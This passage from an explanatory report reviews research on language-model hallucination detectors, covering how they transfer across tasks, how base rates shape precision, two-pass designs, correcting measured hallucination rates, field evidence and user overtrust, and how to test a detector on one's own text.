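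Specialist training can also make a detector less useful on other material. When the ToolHACE team tested their best model on Russian text, its average F1 fell from 95.4 to 46.6, and its F1 for omitted information fell from 93.3 to 0.8.

Training on other hallucination datasets gave mixed results on *ToolHACE*. The same small Qwen model beat the prompted models with a score of 72.0 after training on RAGTruth, but scored only 55.7 after training on PsiloQA, a multilingual dataset. ModernBERT, a smaller model that labels text, did far worse after training on PsiloQA. Its base version scored 28.8 and flagged nearly every sound answer.

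Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness with long texts. On TRIVIA+, the fine-tuned model had an F1 of 0.725 when the source was under 1,000 characters but only 0.504 when it was over 5,000. With instructions alone, Claude's score fell less, from 0.712 to 0.621.

The loss isn't inevitable. In *HuDEx*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on dialogues and question answering. On summaries, which it wasn't trained on, their detector was 77.9% accurate, compared with 61.9% for GPT-4o. But on general user requests, it was 72.6% accurate, compared with 78.0% for GPT-4o.

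Reinforcement learning may help a detector learn skills that transfer to other tasks. In *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), a detector whose reasoning was trained only on question answering also improved at checking descriptions of structured data, with F1 rising from 72.2 to 81.4. However, both tasks came from RAGTruth, so this result doesn't test transfer to another dataset's sources and annotation rules.

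## Can a language model be relied on as an automatic fact-checker?

A language model can help people find hallucinations, but text it doesn't flag may still contain some. How much this matters depends on how common hallucinations are and on whether an organization uses the model's verdicts to block text, to choose what a person should check, or to measure how often a system hallucinates.

### When errors are rare

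Suppose a chatbot makes 10,000 statements, and 200 of them (2%) are hallucinated. The table compares two hypothetical detectors, one that flags statements readily and one that is more cautious.

| | Ready detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Hallucinated statements caught | 180 | 80 |
| Hallucinated statements missed | 20 | 120 |
| False alarms | 490 | 49 |
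| Precision | 27% | 62% |
| F1 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but it applies to 9,800 sound statements, while the recall of 90% applies to only 200 hallucinated ones. Almost three quarters of the ready detector's flags are therefore wrong. If half of the statements were hallucinated, the same detector would have a precision of 95%. The general formula, where *h* is the hallucinated share of the statements, is:

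> precision = *h* × recall / (*h* × recall + (1 − *h*) × false-alarm rate)

Precision measured on a test set full of errors, such as FINAL, is too optimistic for ordinary text, which has fewer errors. F1 can also mislead. Here it is higher for the cautious detector, even though that detector misses six times as many errors as the other.

### Blocking text or sending it to a person

The cautious detector is usually the better choice for automatic blocking, because nobody checks the verdicts before they take effect. It would wrongly block 49 statements instead of 490. But it would also let through 120 hallucinated statements, so about 1.2% of the statements that weren't blocked would still be hallucinated.

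The ready detector catches 100 more errors but raises 441 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a missed error does more than about 4.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true of a chatbot that gives drug doses, especially if it can refer users to a pharmacist when an answer is blocked. It is less likely to be true of a chatbot that recommends films.

The ready detector is better suited to human review. The next table assumes that reviewers are always right and need six minutes per statement, about as long as experts spent on each response in ReaLMistake.

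| What people check | Statements | Hours | Errors found | Time per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 hours |
| The ready detector's flags | 670 | 67 | 180 | 22 minutes |
| The cautious detector's flags | 129 | 13 | 80 | 10 minutes |

Switching from the cautious detector to the ready one would add 54 hours of work and find 100 more errors, or about 32 minutes per error. That is still much faster than reading everything. A detector with a precision of 27% can therefore save reviewers a lot of time, though they may stop taking its flags seriously because most are wrong.

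The workload also depends on which verdicts count as flags. Zhang and Abernethy (2024), in *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT models could tell if scientific articles supported the statements that cited them. Given the title, abstract and three excerpts from the cited article, GPT-4o identified 87% of the unsupported citations but only 35% of the fully supported ones. It tended to label the other supported citations "partially substantiated", often over differences that researchers would accept. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, faulted a citation because the cited article, which was about a family of chemicals, didn't mention copper. A journal could reduce its reviewers' work by sending them only the citations a model labels unsupported. Earlier studies found reference error rates of 11% to 41%, so false alarms would also be less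 of a problem than in the chatbot example.

### A wide first pass and a strict second one

A second check can remove some of the ready detector's false alarms. Suppose it examines the 670 flagged statements and keeps 90% of the real errors and 10% of the false alarms. That leaves 162 real errors and 49 false alarms, for a precision of 77%. The cautious detector also raises 49 false alarms but catches only 80 errors.

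The pass that flags possible errors broadly must come first, because a cautious first pass would permanently discard some errors, as the yes-or-no filter did in FINAL. The second pass must also correctly judge the cases the first got wrong, which may be difficult if both use the same model.

Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025), in *HalluDetect*, built a two-pass detector for chatbots that advise people in India on consumer law:

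1. The program retrieves twice as many legal documents as the chatbot used and summarizes the earlier conversation. A language model then lists the statements in the reply that seem unsupported.
2. The model rates the severity of each suspected error from 1 to 5, and the program drops everything below 4.

In a reply about consumer courts in the state of Tripura, the first pass listed a consumer commission's location, two phone numbers and a closing offer of further help, none of which appeared in the documents. The second pass rated the offer 1 and removed it from the list, but kept the location and phone numbers because mistakes there could mislead someone seeking help.

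The researchers compared HalluDetect with two existing detectors on 115 conversations between legal experts and a chatbot.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| HHEM 2.1 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| HalluDetect with Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

With GPT-4o-mini, HalluDetect had much higher precision than the existing detectors and almost the same recall. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second pass, because the other detectors were built for single exchanges and often flagged polite remarks and questions. The annotators also used HalluDetect when labeling the conversations, which may have inflated its recall.

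The system still made mistakes. It missed a false address for an Air India office, and it wrongly flagged an email address that the user had supplied earlier in the conversation. Its severity filter may also drop harmless true additions, so its results measure how often a chatbot makes serious errors, not how closely it follows its documents.

Anaokar and colleagues estimate that the detector needs about 23 minutes of computing time per conversation, compared with 9 minutes for the chatbot. That makes it better suited to auditing finished conversations than to checking replies before users see them.

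*Hallucination Detection in LLM-enriched Product Listings* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an older Amazon system whose first pass took much less computation. The system checked details that a language model had added to product pages, such as color and size. A program first compared each detail with the seller's information, using methods as simple as matching words. Claude 2, a model from 2023, then checked only the details without a good match. Nearly all the comparison methods left it less than 14% of the details to check.

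Amazon published the scores only as multiples of undisclosed targets. Between the first and second passes, the best F1 rose from 1.09 to 1.10 times the target on short entries like color, but fell from 0.41 to no more than 0.39 times the target on long descriptions. Claude often couldn't tell a hallucination from a reasonable inference. For example, when a listing recommended a sandal for walking, human annotators accepted this as common sense, but the system flagged it.

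Adding solved examples to Claude's prompt helped slightly on long descriptions, but on short entries it lowered the best system's F1 from 1.10 to 1.04 times the target. Jiang and colleagues noticed that, when given examples, Claude mostly flagged cases that resembled them.

### Measuring how often a system hallucinates

The simplest way to estimate a system's hallucination rate is to count the flags. In the chatbot example, the ready detector would report a rate of 6.7% and the cautious one 1.3%, although the true rate is 2%. The count is right only if missed errors and false alarms happen to cancel out:

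> reported rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

If 10% of a system's statements are hallucinated, a detector with a recall of 0.40 and a false-alarm rate of 2% will flag 5.8% of all statements (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.02). The system's hallucination rate will therefore appear to be only a little over half its true value.

We can solve the equation for the true rate:

> true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)
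>
> = (0.058 − 0.02) / (0.40 − 0.02) = 0.10

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978. It assumes that the detector does better than guessing, meaning that its recall is higher than its false-alarm rate (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the uncorrected rate can be too high as well as too low. The detector in this example understates the rate when more than about 3.2% of statements are hallucinated and overstates it when fewer are. If a developer cut the true rate from 10% to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 5.8% to 2.4%.

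The correction works only if recall and the false-alarm rate are the same on the new text as on the labeled text used to measure them. The share of hallucinations can differ between the two, but the hallucinations must be about equally hard to detect. Suppose the labeled text contains mostly contradictions, while the new text contains mostly true additions, which models often miss. If recall drops from 0.40 to 0.25, the detector reports 4.3%, and the correction gives 6.1% instead of the true rate of 10%.

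The corrected rate is also less precise than it looks. Suppose we estimate recall and the false-alarm rate from 100 hallucinated and 100 sound statements, then run the detector on 10,000 new ones. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected 10% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. If people instead labeled 200 random statements from the new text, the margin would be about 4 points, without any detector.

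A better detector can make the correction worthwhile. Lee and colleagues tested how well seven models predicted which of two answers people preferred on Chatbot Arena. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat a direct estimate from the same number of human labels. On AlpacaEval, another test of answer quality, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

Reusing old labels saves work but can be risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied Youden's *J*, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. The correction for a judge's errors divides by *J*, so a low value magnifies any mistake in the other numbers. When Gemma 4 31B graded answers to biology questions, its *J* was 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for those by Gemma 3 12B. Applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models can reverse a comparison, and in the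 biology test the correction confidently favored the wrong model.

A method called PPI++ was more stable in Fiedler's simulations. It starts with the rate people found in a labeled sample of a system's output, then adjusts it according to how the detector's verdicts differ between that sample and a larger unlabeled set. But it generally needs a new labeled sample for each system.

### Evidence from real use

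A detector can also fail because nothing acts on its results. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used automatically generated conversations to test a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in a set of 100 conversations, but the system's final check flagged none of them. The wider study found hallucinations, such as invented statistics and items wrongly added to an order, as well as failures to follow the ordering procedure.

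The language model that graded the conversations wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220. But the final check responded only to technical failures and fixed rules, so the notes had no effect. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't help here because, with no flags, the reported rate, recall and false-alarm rate are all zero, and the formula becomes 0/0.

Evidence from the social network X is more encouraging. Its Community Notes feature lets users propose notes that add context to misleading posts, and notes appear publicly if people who usually disagree rate them as helpful. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) used a language model with web search to write 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

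Politically moderate raters scored the model's notes about 10 percentage points higher than human notes. The advantage shrank toward both political extremes, especially on the right. 13% of the model's notes qualified for public display, compared with 18% of human notes, but the model's notes usually came later and received fewer ratings. Among people who rated every note on a post, the model's notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness score (0.21 versus 0.18).

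These results show that a model can write fact-checks that people find helpful. They don't show how many false posts it would catch, because users had already flagged the posts as potentially misleading and the system wrote a note only when it had enough evidence. Helpfulness ratings also don't measure accuracy directly.

In *Knowledge-Grounded Detection of Factual Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Ceccarelli, Raganato and Viviani (2025) gave a small Llama model text from the first web page that Google returned. This text generally improved detection, but the results depended heavily on how relevant and precise it was.

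### What people make of a missing flag

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on model outputs without checking them. More than half reported mistakes at work from relying on them too much. An automatic fact-checker could make this worse if users assume that any claim it doesn't flag is correct.

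Related experiments suggest that highlighting or labeling text may lead people to trust false content. In *HoT* (2025), students judged whether a model's answers to math and reading questions were correct. Those who saw answers with supporting facts highlighted recognized 84% of the correct answers but only 55% of the wrong ones. The researchers concluded that highlights tend to make an answer seem accurate. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) raises a similar concern that labeling AI-written text may increase trust in false content that has no label.

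Flags can also make people too suspicious. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance on a model but led people to reject more correct answers.

Explicit verdicts can move people's beliefs toward the truth or away from it. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants who received personalized replies from a model moved their ratings toward the truth by an average of 0.35, compared with 0.1 in the control group. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested a live fact-checking chatbot and found that wrong verdicts also significantly influenced users' beliefs.

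None of these experiments directly measures the effect of a missed error. A trial could give two groups the same text containing a false statement. One group would see the text unchecked, and the other would see it with a detector's flags on other errors but not on that statement. If the second group believed the statement more often, the missing flag would have misled them.

### How far to trust the labels

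Faulty reference labels can make a good detector look inaccurate. In DeFacto, the dataset behind FINAL, 128 of the 500 summaries labeled as sound contained errors, so a perfect detector would appear to raise false alarms on about 26% of those 500. Even FINAL's corrected labels involve some judgement. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues had two annotators review the same 150 examples, the annotators agreed on 88% of their decisions.

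Label mistakes matter more when hallucinations are rare. In the chatbot example, if annotators recognize all 200 hallucinated statements but also mislabel 1% of the sound ones, they label 98 sound statements as hallucinated. A perfect detector would then seem to catch only 200 of 298 hallucinations, a recall of 67%. A second person should therefore check every statement that the first annotator marks as hallucinated.

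Annotators in the mental-health study had an average F1 of only 0.54, and scores differed by group. Members of the public averaged 0.667, patients 0.623, and mental-health researchers 0.406. No group had more than 17 people, but expertise didn't guarantee agreement with the labels.

Hussain and colleagues say their best classifier, which had an F1 of 0.717, is comparable to an individual annotator. The comparison may favor the classifier, because hallucinations probably made up half of its test sample but seem to have been rarer in the annotators' samples, some of which contained none.

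### Testing a detector before relying on it

Published scores vary too much between tasks to replace a test on an organization's own text. Checking only the flagged statements isn't enough either, because it reveals nothing about missed errors. With the cautious detector from the first example, a test could work like this:

1. People check all 129 flagged statements and find that 80 are hallucinated.
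2. They also check 1,000 random unflagged statements without knowing the detector's verdicts. They should find about 12 hallucinations.
3. Scaling up to all 9,871 unflagged statements gives an estimate of about 120 missed hallucinations.
4. Precision is 80/129, or 62%, and estimated recall is 80/(80 + 120), or 40%.

Finding 12 hallucinations in the sample is consistent with a true recall from about 28% to 57%, so a small difference in recall between two prompts may be due to chance.

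The results should include separate figures for precision and recall, the false-alarm rate, and the share of statements that were hallucinated. Without that share, readers can't work out how precise the detector would be on other text.

The team can use the same labeled statements to test whether solved examples help. A fair comparison keeps the instruction fixed and tests a zero-shot prompt against several sets of examples, because a single set may be unusually good or bad. The team should keep the examples out of the test, choose the prompt on one part of the data, and measure its performance on another. If recall and false alarms both rise, the examples may only have lowered the model's threshold for flagging a statement.

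The team should repeat the test whenever the detector, its prompt, the type of text or the model that writes it changes. Reusing the same labeled cases makes versions easy to compare, and adding new ones can reveal new kinds of error. The team can also plant a few known errors to confirm that a flag blocks the text or reaches a reviewer.
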